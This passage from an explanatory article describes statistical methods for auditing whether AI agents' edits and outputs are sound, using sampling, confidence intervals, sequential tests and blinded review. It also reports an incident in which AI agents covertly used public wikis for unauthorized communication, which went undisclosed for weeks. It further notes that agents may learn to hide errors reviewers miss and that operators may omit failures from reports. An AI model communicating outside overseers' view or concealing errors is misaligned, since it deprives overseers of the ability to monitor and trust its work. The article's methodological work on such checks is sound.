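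For the agent's edits, the null set is the 950 that nobody removed. If the resolver checks a random 190 of them and finds 40 unsound, that implies about 200 unsound edits among the 950. Editors had already removed 50 unsound ones, so they caught 50 out of 250, a recall of 20%. This is the detection probability *d*, which the resolver previously had to take from research on hoaxes and planted fibs. Only about 75% of the original thousand edits were sound, so the forecast of 90% was wrong.

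In a case that the law firm Hunton describes, a court found the test a reasonable and proportionate way to estimate what the agreed keywords had missed. The other side would receive any relevant documents in the sample and could then ask for more.

That last step can start a new argument. In Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent case about a portable fan worn around the neck, the sample turned up two relevant documents. O2COOL wanted further searches, and Deal Genius refused, according to the court's decision on FindLaw. Deal Genius argued that the new search wouldn't find anything related to those two documents, and that O2COOL had missed a seven-day deadline for raising the issue. A forecast can avoid such a dispute by stating in advance what sample result would make the answer yes.

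The reviewers may also be biased. ACEDS warns that people judge documents differently when they know that every document has already been rejected. People auditing an agent's surviving edits could have the opposite bias, since they know that other editors left those edits alone.

### Nonsense papers that nobody had looked for

A random sample is good for estimating how common something is, but it can easily miss very rare things, such as computer-generated nonsense papers. In 2005, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that produces grammatical but meaningless computer science papers. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, they wanted to prove that many conferences accepted papers without proper review. The program was free online, and other people began to use it.

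The computer scientist Cyril Labbé started cataloguing SCIgen papers in 2012 and found them in more than 30 sets of conference proceedings. Publishers withdrew over 120 papers in 2014. Labbé told *Nature* that the papers were easy to detect with the right software, but that there could be more because the subscription databases didn't allow automatic downloads of everything (reprinted in Scientific American, 2014).

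Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, built a detector for SCIgen's grammar and found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Someone had edited the bibliographies of some of these papers to cite genuine papers, which raises the genuine papers' citation counts. Publishers had retracted or quietly removed only 46 of the 243. These papers had therefore met the condition "published and not withdrawn", in some cases for years, although anyone in the field who read a page should have seen that it was gibberish.

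Cabanac and Labbé estimated that there were about 75 such papers per million in computing. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 papers would have a nearly even chance of containing none. A targeted search is far better at finding them, but it finds only what it is designed to recognise, so this detector would miss nonsense from a different program. About one in six of its hits was a false alarm.

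People who fake papers have since moved on to other tools. Cabanac, Labbé and Joelving describe "tortured phrases" such as "kidney disappointment", which appear when someone runs stolen text through paraphrasing software to get it past a plagiarism checker. Cabanac also keeps a database of papers with suspected undeclared AI text, which had 1,054 entries when R&D World reported on it. Some papers can be caught because they contain leftover chatbot phrases such as "regenerate response", but this check misses a paper if its author deletes the phrase before submitting.

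### Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki

In 2026, AI agents flooded a site that hardly anyone was using. DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers, hosted in Austria and open to anyone's edits since 2001. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to pass each other answers to timed research tasks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates:

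| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices and starts cleaning up |
| June 16 | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 22 | The edits stop |
| July 1–2 | A last, brief burst of edits |

Few others heard about the incident for months. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that outside researchers found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. Their sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, the day after the story came out (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). A resolver who searched the news in July for cases of agents flooding a public site would not have found this one.

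The published totals differ because the researchers' figure of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis, while the figure of more than 15,000 edits covers only DseWiki, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*. The data the researchers made public include 13,403 edits to DseWiki.

The moderator noticed the posts after nine days, which is fairly quick for a dormant site, but couldn't keep up with them. By Cornelißen's account, the moderator deleted at most about 100 pages by hand every evening, while the agents added about 400 a day. Even if the moderator recognised every bad page, at least three-quarters of a day's new pages would still have been there the next morning. The pages stayed up because there were too many to delete, regardless of how convincing they were. A detection probability measured when people were making the edits may therefore be too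 high for edits made by agents. If an agent makes a thousand edits in an afternoon, volunteers who used to catch a third of errors may catch far fewer.

Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that investigators had identified over ten others within a week, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008. One investigator counted 18 new sites and another group counted 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of the finds were a handful of posts and that much of this was unconfirmed. Januschewsky's *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report the edits that the Wikimedia Foundation found on its own wikis.

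Many of the investigators searched for usernames and text they already knew from DseWiki, so they would have missed agents that left different traces. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the original posts, told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." The incident is evidence of how long unwanted material can stay on a site with one volunteer looking after it, but it is no guide to how good AI edits usually are, because the agents weren't trying to write useful pages.

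### What carries over to forecasts

Forecast resolvers can use the elusion test almost unchanged. They check a random sample of the surviving work, estimate how much of the rest is unsound, and add the work that reviewers rightly removed. For public work such as encyclopedia edits, they can also publish the sample with a verdict on each item, which Twitter couldn't do, so that anyone who disputes the result can look at the same edits.

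Targeted searches can answer a narrower set of questions. Finding 243 nonsense papers shows that there are at least 200, but not what share of AI-written papers are sound. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are none, unless someone has tested how well it finds known cases.

A filter's past performance is a poor guide to its future performance, because spammers adapt. Suppose a filter blocks 90 out of 100 spam messages a day, until the spammers reword them and it blocks only ten. Someone who measured spam by the filter's log would conclude that it had fallen by almost 90%, when nine times as much was getting through. Similarly, reverts of AI edits could fall because the agents have improved or because their mistakes have become harder to spot.

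Unlike spammers, most AI agents aren't trying to get errors past anyone, but training can have a similar effect. If developers train an agent on whether people accept its work, the agent will tend to lose the kinds of error that people notice and keep the kinds that they don't. A detection probability measured on one year's agents may then be too high for the next year's. Platforms keep their estimates current by taking new samples all the time. A forecast usually resolves only once, so its sample should come from the work that the forecast is about.

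Platforms also keep some of their detection rules secret so that spammers can't work around them. A resolver has less need to do so. If the rule is that every cited source must support its sentence, an agent can adapt only by citing sources that support its sentences, which is what the forecast was about. But the resolver needs to keep secret which edits they will check until the agent has finished, because an operator who knew could correct those and leave the rest.

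## Drawing a random sample to audit

An *audit* is a full check of contributions drawn at random, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Unlike the elusion test, which samples only the work that survived, an audit also covers work that people removed, so it can show whether they were right to remove it. The resolver first decides what counts as one contribution and lists them all, which is where an audit most easily goes wrong. The resolver then divides the list into groups by how much scrutiny each contribution has had, draws at random from each group, and has someone check everything drawn.

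### Making the list

The *sampling frame* is the complete list from which the resolver draws the sample. A sample can only represent the work on that list, so leaving off removed work makes an agent look better than it is. For example, if 748 of the thousand edits are sound and all 50 removed edits were unsound, listing only the 950 remaining edits raises the share of sound edits from 74.8% to 78.7%.

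Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day. A list made later from the remaining 719 would show no withdrawals.

Failed attempts are easier to miss because they often leave no public trace. The manuscripts covered 372 problems, and OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So the model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000. These rates are very high for open research problems, but nobody could have calculated them without knowing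 how many problems the model was given. When OpenAI announced ten other results in August, Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To fix this, they chose 68 open problems in advance, gave every AI model one attempt at each with the same $300 budget, and reported all the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and four other models solved none.

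An operator who supplies the list can change the answer by leaving edits off it. In the example, omitting 169 of the 252 unsound edits would make the list 90% sound, and no sample from that list, however large, would reveal the omission. The operator may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by treating a bad first day as a test run or by counting only the tasks that the agent finished.

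Similarly, Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by people's votes, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated by simulation that testing ten versions raises the top score by about 100 points, and its experiments on the site found gains even when the versions were identical or nearly identical. Meta tested 27 versions before one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). Outsiders can't easily correct for this because they usually don't know how many versions were tested. Even if they did, similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them might need the same adjustment as anywhere from five to 19 independent tries. An operator could do the same with edits by running ten accounts and entering only the best one.

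The safest source for the list is therefore the site that hosts the work. The operator names the agent's accounts before the agent starts, and the resolver downloads the site's record of what they did. That record can have gaps. Wikipedia's public list of a user's contributions, for example, leaves out edits to pages that administrators have since deleted, so the resolver should save copies as the agent works or ask an administrator for help. The operator's log may be the only record of attempts that never reach the site. If the operator has to publish the log as it grows, the resolver can at least compare it with the site's record. An edit that appears on the site but not in the log would be a reason to distrust the rest of the log.

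Election auditors have the same problem with ballots. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) lists a "ballot manifest", an inventory of the paper ballots, among the requirements for risk-limiting audits. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that doesn't need one. Auditors include each ballot with a fixed probability, independently of the others, so they can begin at the polling place on election night. A resolver could likewise pick each new edit with a 20% probability as it appears, and save a copy of the ones picked before anyone can delete them. The resolver would still have to see every edit and keep the picks secret from the operator.

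### What counts as one edit, and which ones to draw

The resolver has to decide what counts as one contribution before seeing any results. If an agent writes a paragraph and saves the page five times, that could be one contribution or five, and either rule can work. In the OpenAI release, the three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, but all three withdrawals trace back to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. The resolver should also decide in advance which version to judge. Leech and colleagues count 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, and whether those were sound depends on whether the resolver judges them before or after the repair.

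Next, the resolver divides the list into *strata*, parts that they sample separately. For unchecked work, it is natural to divide the list by how much scrutiny each contribution has had. The thousand edits have two strata, edits to busy pages and edits to quiet pages. The mathematics release could be divided by whether a computer had checked the complete proof, which was true of 42% of the results by Leech and colleagues' count. For those results, the resolver only has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, while someone has to read the other proofs in full.

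The resolver numbers the edits in each stratum and uses a random number generator to pick the sample. If the resolver publishes the numbered list first, then takes the generator's starting value from something nobody involved controls, such as a later lottery draw, others can confirm that the resolver didn't keep drawing until a convenient sample came up.

Reviewers then have to check every edit in the sample, including the tedious ones. Replacing an edit because its source is out of print could bias the sample, since edits with obscure sources may well be wrong more often. If 105 of 150 sampled edits are sound, but reviewers skip 15 of the unsound ones because the sources are hard to get, the sound share appears to be 78% instead of 70%. If some edits can't be checked, the resolver can calculate the result twice, counting them all as sound and then all as unsound, and see whether the forecast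 resolves differently.

Errors in edits often share a cause, for example when an agent takes the closing dates of 40 railway stations from one bad website. If the forecast is about this batch of a thousand edits and the resolver draws edits one at a time, shared errors do not bias the audit, because every edit has the same chance of selection. They matter more if the resolver draws whole pages and checks every edit on them, or uses the sample to predict the agent's next thousand edits. In either case, 200 checks may provide much less information than 200 independent ones.

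### How many edits to check

If 10% of an agent's edits are unsound, the chance that *n* randomly chosen edits are all sound is 0.9^*n*, which is 5.2% for 28 edits and 4.7% for 29. So if 29 randomly chosen edits all pass, an auditor can conclude with the usual 95% confidence that at least 90% of the agent's edits are sound, because a worse agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 29 checks.

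When *n* checks find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It takes 59 clean checks to support the claim that at least 95% of the work is sound, and 299 to support the claim that at least 99% is.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents, though. An agent whose edits are 95% sound would get through 29 checks without a failure only 23% of the time. A larger sample that allows some failures passes more good agents without making it easier for agents below 90% to pass. Passing the test in any row of this table supports "at least 90% sound" with 95% confidence.

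| Failures allowed | Checks needed | Chance that an agent with 95% sound edits passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |

The resolver has to choose the row in advance. Someone who starts with 29 checks, finds a failure, and then moves on to 46 and then 61 gives the agent several chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

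When a sample contains failures, the resolver also needs an interval for the share of work that is sound. A 95% interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true share in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the sample that is sound and *n* is the sample size. It relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for shares near 0% or 100%. If all 29 edits sampled from 1,000 are sound, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly rules out any error in the other 971.

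Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data for which they knew the true rates. Even with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. They recommend the *Wilson interval*:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for small samples with yes-or-no results. The main alternative is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which Bowyer and colleagues find wider than necessary. For 47 sound edits out of 50, the three methods give:

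| Method | 95% interval for the sound share |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 87.4% to 100.6% |
| Wilson | 83.8% to 97.9% |
| Exact | 83.5% to 98.7% |

The choice between Wilson and exact will rarely matter, but the question should name one, in case the result is close.

### Auditing the thousand edits

The resolver draws 50 edits from busy pages and 150 from quiet ones. Checking these 200 edits at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, while checking all 1,000 would take more than 80.

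| | Edits made | Checked | Sound | Sound share | 95% interval (Wilson) | Sound edits implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy pages | 200 | 50 | 47 | 94% | 84% to 98% | 188 |
| Quiet pages | 800 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 62% to 77% | 560 |
| All pages | 1,000 | 200 | 152 | 74.8% (weighted) | | 748 |

The overall estimate weights each stratum by its share of all edits, which gives 0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 70% = 74.8%. Dividing 152 by 200 would give 76%, which is close only because the sample had nearly the same mix of pages as the full list. If the resolver had checked 100 edits from each stratum and found the same rates, 82% of the sample would have been sound, but the weighted estimate would still be 74.8%.

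The standard error of the weighted estimate is

√(0.2² × 0.94 × 0.06/50 + 0.8² × 0.70 × 0.30/150) = 3.1 percentage points

and 1.96 times that is about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%. This calculation uses the textbook approximation, which is acceptable here because most of the uncertainty comes from the quiet pages, where the sample includes plenty of both sound and unsound edits. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives almost the same range, 68% to 80%. The forecast of at least 90% fails clearly, even though 95% of the edits survived.

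Dividing the pages into strata ensures that the resolver has enough checks to report both kinds of page. A simple random sample of 200 edits would have included only about 40 from busy pages, and possibly fewer by chance. The strata did not make the overall estimate more precise, as a simple random sample of that size would have had an interval of about the same width.

The audit also gives a detection probability for each kind of page. If every removed edit was unsound, editors caught 10 of about 12 unsound edits on busy pages, or 83%, and 40 of about 240 on quiet pages, or 17%. The estimate for busy pages is very uncertain because it depends on three failures in a sample of 50. Busy pages could plausibly have had as many as 32 unsound edits, which would lower the detection probability to 31%. For quiet pages, the detection probability is between about 13% and 22%.

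The resolver can test the assumption about removals by checking all 50 removed edits, which takes about four more hours. If ten of the 40 that editors removed from quiet pages prove sound, perhaps because editors deleted them for being AI-written, editors caught only 30 of the 240 unsound edits, or 12.5%. The estimate that 74.8% of the edits are sound would not change, because it comes from the reviewers' verdicts on the sample.

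The number of further checks worth doing depends on how close the result is to the threshold. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many checks, or somewhat fewer when the sample is a large part of the list. Getting this estimate to within three points would require checking about 445 of the thousand edits, and would not change the answer. But if the true share were 88%, the resolver would have to check about half the edits to be reasonably sure that it was below 90%.

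### Stopping when the answer is clear

The resolver could also check edits one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Election officials do this in a *risk-limiting audit*, which compares the reported result with a random sample of paper ballots. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. With a limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count if the reported result is wrong.

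*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes four early audits of this kind and contrasts them with audits that check a fixed percentage of the ballots, which generally don't control this risk. A fixed percentage may be far more than a landslide requires and far too little for a close race. Ottoboni and colleagues calculated that, with a 5% risk limit, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 American states if the reported margins were right. Close races require much larger samples. In Tasmania, the deciding margin in a 2016 Senate count was about 0.02% of the ballots. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) estimates that auditors would have had to inspect roughly 16,000 ballots at a 5% risk limit, even if they found no errors.

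This design would suit the thousand edits badly if copied exactly. The "reported result" would be that at least 90% are sound, and the audit could stop early only to confirm it. Because that claim is false, the audit would very probably continue until someone had checked all thousand edits. A full count is worth the effort in an election because it settles who won, but a resolver would rather be able to stop early when the answer is no as well.

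Wald's sequential test, an older method, can end with a finding for or against the agent. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) describes it as the test that needs the smallest sample to keep both kinds of error below chosen limits. The resolver picks two rates to tell apart, such as 90% sound and 75% sound, and keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each unsound edit multiplies the score by 2.5, because unsound edits are 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate (25% against 10%). Each sound edit multiplies it by 5/6, the same ratio for sound edits (75% against 90%). The resolver concludes that the agent is at the lower rate if the score reaches 19, and at the higher rate if it falls to 1/19. Those limits keep the chance of each error at about 5%.

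Six unsound edits among the first 20 would be just enough to bring the score to 19. If the true rate were 74.8%, the test would take about 30 checks on average, compared with 200 in the audit above.

The test needs fewer checks because choosing between two answers is easier than estimating the rate of sound edits. Seventeen sound edits in a row would end the test in the agent's favour, but they wouldn't rule out a true rate of 84%. The test works well when the resolver expects a lopsided result and would accept either answer for an agent in between. It doesn't suit a forecast that depends on whether the rate is 89% or 91%. It also gives forecasters little more than a yes or no, since 30 checks give only a rough estimate of the rate.

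If resolvers try to reduce the number of checks by recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each one and stopping once it lies entirely on one side of 90%, their overall chance of error rises above 5%. Each recalculation is another chance to be misled. A *confidence sequence* avoids this by giving a series of intervals, one after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Each is somewhat wider than an ordinary interval, but the resolver may stop at any point. *RiLACS* (2021) builds risk-limiting audits from such sequences.

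### Checking the most important work first

Financial auditors have a reason to favor large transactions when they sample, because a mistake in a million-dollar sale matters more than one in a ten-dollar sale. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu et al., 2023) presents a way to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. Each transaction's chance of selection is proportional to its value. In simulations, this needed far fewer checks than giving every transaction the same chance, especially when a few transactions were much larger than the rest. The simplest version of equal-chance sampling required checking every transaction before the estimate was precise enough.

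The equivalent for an encyclopedia is to sample edits in proportion to their views. Like the platforms' view-weighted figures, this suits a forecast about how often readers will encounter an error, but not one about the share of edits that are sound. With the view counts assumed earlier, only about four of 200 checks would fall on rarely viewed pages. The resolver could reweight the results, but those four checks would still have to represent 800 edits.

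Shekhar and colleagues' other idea, which is useful in both cases, is to have an AI system score each transaction for how likely it is to be wrong. The auditor uses the scores to decide what to check or to make the estimate more precise. The auditor doesn't need to trust the scores, because one version of the method measures how well they match the human findings as the audit goes on and gives them little weight if they are uninformative. A resolver could have a language model compare every edit with its source, then check more of the edits it scores as likely to be wrong. But every edit must keep some known chance of selection. If the model scores a wrong edit as likely to be right because it makes the same mistake as the agent, only a random check will find the error.

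### Using two reviewers to estimate what both missed

So far the examples have assumed that reviewers find every error in the edits they check. *Capture–recapture* estimates how many they miss. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, catch another batch, and see how many already have marks. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. Software engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how many faults are in a program. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes the calculation for two reviewers, which requires each one's count and the number of faults that both found:

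estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose two people independently check the 150 quiet-page edits. One finds 36 unsound edits, the other finds 40, and 32 are on both lists. The estimated total of unsound edits is 36 × 40/32 = 45. Together the reviewers found 44, so they probably missed about one. This estimate leaves 105 sound edits, or 70%. With only the first reviewer, the resolver would have recorded 114, or 76%.

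The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally hard to find. In practice some errors are much harder to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 60 unsound edits. Forty are easy, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other 20 depend on a book that few libraries have, and each reviewer catches only 10% of them. Each reviewer will then find about 38, with about 33 in common, and the formula will give an estimate of about 44. Two long, similar lists may therefore only show that both reviewers found the easy errors.

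*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for errors of unequal difficulty, reviewers of unequal skill, or both. These versions need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

Two copies of the same language model would be a poor pair of reviewers because they share blind spots, but reviewers can also be too different. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes an AI tool that caught almost none of the false citations and arithmetic mistakes in work it had produced, while a separate auditing tool caught almost all of them. Combining such tools is an excellent way to find errors, but their lists would hardly overlap. The formula divides by the number of errors that appear on both lists, so it can't be used when that number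 is zero.

A second reviewer doubles the work of an audit, so adding one is worthwhile mainly for long or difficult work, such as a large code change or a proof, where even a careful person will miss things. For short edits, the resolver could have a second person check only a random part of the sample. The resolver can also measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in their copies, without touching the live site.

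### When people checked only what looked suspicious

Sometimes there is no time for an audit, and the resolver has only the checks that other people happened to make, mostly of edits that already looked wrong. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy can determine whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above some threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

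*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. For each test result, the correction takes the rate of disease among patients whose condition doctors verified and uses it to estimate how many of the unverified patients have the disease.

People are known to have checked 60 of the 800 quiet-page edits, and 40 of those 60 were wrong. Suppose 80 of the 800 looked suspicious, perhaps because an automated tool had flagged them, and people checked these much more often than the rest.

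| | Edits | Checked | Unsound among those checked | Unsound edits implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked suspicious | 80 | 45 | 36 (80%) | 64 |
| Looked normal | 720 | 15 | 4 (27%) | 192 |
| All quiet pages | 800 | 60 | 40 (67%) | 256 |

The correction lowers the unsound share from 67% to 32%. Without it, the tool also seems better at catching errors than it is, and worse at leaving sound edits alone. Of the 40 errors that people found, 36 were in flagged edits, which suggests that the tool catches 90% of errors. The corrected figure is 64 of 256, or 25%. The tool flagged nine of the 20 sound edits that people checked, but only about 3% of all sound edits by the corrected figures. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medicine, where verifying only the positive results makes a test seem better at detecting disease and worse at identifying healthy people.

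The corrected 32% is uncertain because three-quarters of the implied errors are extrapolated from just 15 checks. The Wilson interval for four out of 15 runs from 11% to 52%, which alone would put the unsound share of all quiet-page edits anywhere from 18% to 55%. If only 5% of the normal-looking edits were unsound, 15 checks would have a 46% chance of finding none, in which case the correction would estimate that all 720 were sound. The paper on PSA testing found the same weakness, that the method is inadequate when the test misses few cases.

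The method also assumes that, among edits that looked equally suspicious, the ones people checked were no worse than the rest. That is doubtful, since a reader who opened a source probably had a reason that the flag didn't record. A resolver can fix both problems by checking a random sample of the normal-looking edits. Even 100 such checks would be far more informative than the 15 that people happened to make.

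A Google DeepMind project shows how this could work on a larger scale. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran an AI system in December 2025 on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were listed as open. The system's own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians graded those. They found 137 fundamentally flawed, 12 ambiguous and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem as intended. The disclosure is unusually complete, but it can't show how many correct answers the verifier rejected. If the mathematicians had also graded a random 60 of the 488 rejected answers and found none correct, the 3/*n* rule would have put an upper limit of about 5%, or 24 answers, on the correct ones among the 488.

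## Judging the sampled work

Of Google DeepMind's 212 graded answers to Erdős's problems, 30% were successes, or 6% if an answer had to address the problem as intended. A larger sample would not have settled which standard to use. The audit of the thousand edits found 74.8% of them sound, but that figure likewise depends on how accurately people judged the 200 edits in the sample.

### Writing the standard first

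The resolver should write down what counts as sound before anyone opens a sampled edit. For an encyclopedia, the standard might be that the cited source supports every claim in the edit and that the edit belongs in the article. The standard should also cover awkward cases, such as a correct edit with a spelling mistake, or an edit that gets one of three facts wrong. Judges who decide these cases as they come up may lean towards the answer they expect without noticing.

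Testing the standard on 20 edits from outside the sample takes less than two hours and will usually show which parts are unclear. After that, the resolver should publish the standard and not change it.

A pilot on Wikipedia's Android app shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Many Wikipedia articles have a short description, such as "Territory of Canada" for Yukon, which readers see in search results. In *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App*, Šakota, Brant and colleagues (2026) tested Descartes, a language model that writes these descriptions. The app offered editors two suggestions, which they could accept, alter or ignore. Descartes dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, so the results don't show how well current models write.

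In six weeks, 256 editors published 2,125 machine-written descriptions, and other editors reverted 20 of them, or 0.9%. Volunteers from the Wikipedia community then graded a large batch of descriptions, saying whether they would revert or rewrite each one. They were to choose "revert" only if a description was so bad that minor edits would make no sense. The last column of this table is what remains after subtracting the other two.

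| Description | Would revert | Would rewrite | Would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, accepted by an editor | 2.3% | 25.0% | 72.7% |
| Written by an editor who could have used a suggestion | 5.7% | 38.4% | 55.9% |
| Written by an editor with no suggestion available | 15.0% | 25.8% | 59.2% |

Of the machine-written descriptions, 97.7% were not bad enough to revert, and 72.7% were good enough to leave alone. A forecast that at least 90% would be "sound" would therefore come true by the first standard and fail by the second.

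The pilot also offers a rough check on how well reverts measure quality. If the graders' rates held for all 2,125 descriptions, about 49 deserved reverting, more than twice as many as editors reverted, and about 530 others needed rewriting. These totals are approximate because the graders saw only descriptions from editors who had agreed to detailed logging. The app also had a button for reporting bad suggestions, but only 0.5% of editors used it.

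The model did well against people in this comparison, but editors had already rejected or never looked at 62% of its suggestions. The first row therefore describes a model and an editor working together, and the 2.3% can't be used for a forecast about an agent that edits alone. The editor's experience also mattered, since accepted suggestions averaged 4.4 out of 5 when the editor had made more than 50 edits and 3.6 when they had made fewer.

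The answer to a forecasting question about whether AI descriptions are "as good as human ones" would also have depended on which measure its writer chose. Graders would have reverted human descriptions several times as often as machine ones, but the average grades were almost equal, at 4.2 for human descriptions and 4.1 for accepted machine ones. People presumably wrote more of the very good descriptions as well as more of the very bad ones.

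### Hiding who wrote what

Šakota and colleagues do not report whether the graders knew which descriptions came from the machine. Many people have strong views about AI-written work, so a judge who knows the author may judge the authorship rather than the work. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected code changes that maintainers of open-source projects had labelled as AI "slop". Some maintainers gave concrete reasons, such as code that failed to build. Others objected on principle or wrote that a change "looks AI to me", and most gave no reason. The verdicts without concrete reasons may often have been right, but nobody could tell from them how much of the code worked.

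To hide authorship, the resolver can give judges a copy of each passage before and after the edit, with the account name, date and edit summary removed. The copy should also leave out the outcome, which here is whether the edit survived, because a judge who knows that an edit lasted 90 days may give it the benefit of the doubt. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with checking labels assigned by AI, likewise keeps its human readers from knowing the outcome under study.

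Hiding who made each edit achieves nothing if the judges know that an AI made all of them. The resolver therefore needs to include human edits of the same kind, made to the same pages at about the same time, and show the judges all the edits in random order. The human edits also show how strict the judges are. If the judges fail 40% of edits by experienced human editors, they are probably applying a harsher standard than the question writer intended. A forecast that 90% of the AI's edits will be sound still requires 90% to pass, but readers can see how demanding that requirement was. Resolving a forecast about parity with people requires comparing the two pass rates, so the resolver needs as many human edits as AI edits.

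Judges can sometimes recognise an AI's style even when the work is blinded. The resolver can check for this by asking them to guess the author after each verdict. If they guess right no more often than chance, the blinding worked. If they are usually right, the resolver should publish that with the result.

METR used most of these precautions in its blind study of whether maintainers would merge AI code, published in March 2026. It showed the maintainers patches in private copies of their own projects, restored to an earlier state, and deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind. The maintainers may still have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had already merged them.

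Agents' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automated tests did, even after METR adjusted for how often the same maintainers rejected human patches. The standard error was 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, although they had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and these count as failures only if the forecast is about mergeable code rather than working code. When METR lowered the bar to count any patch that the maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

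In a smaller METR study of an older model, reviewers found none of four changes that had passed their tests ready to merge. With such a small sample, the true share of passing changes that were ready could have been as high as 53%. The March 2026 figures are much more reliable, though they too cover only older models. In METR's data, test scores may also have been rising about ten points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance. That difference shrank to four points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only the best model at each date, so it is too uncertain for forecasters to extrapolate.

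### How often two judges agree

If two judges often disagree about the same edit, at least one of them is often wrong, or the standard is too vague. The simplest measure is the share of edits on which they agree, but two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pick their few failures at random. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

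Cohen's kappa is 1 when two reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The two reviewers of the 150 quiet-page edits judged 36 and 40 of them unsound, with 32 in common. They agreed on 138 edits, or 92%. Reviewers who marked edits unsound at random, at those same rates, would agree on about 62%, so kappa is 0.79.

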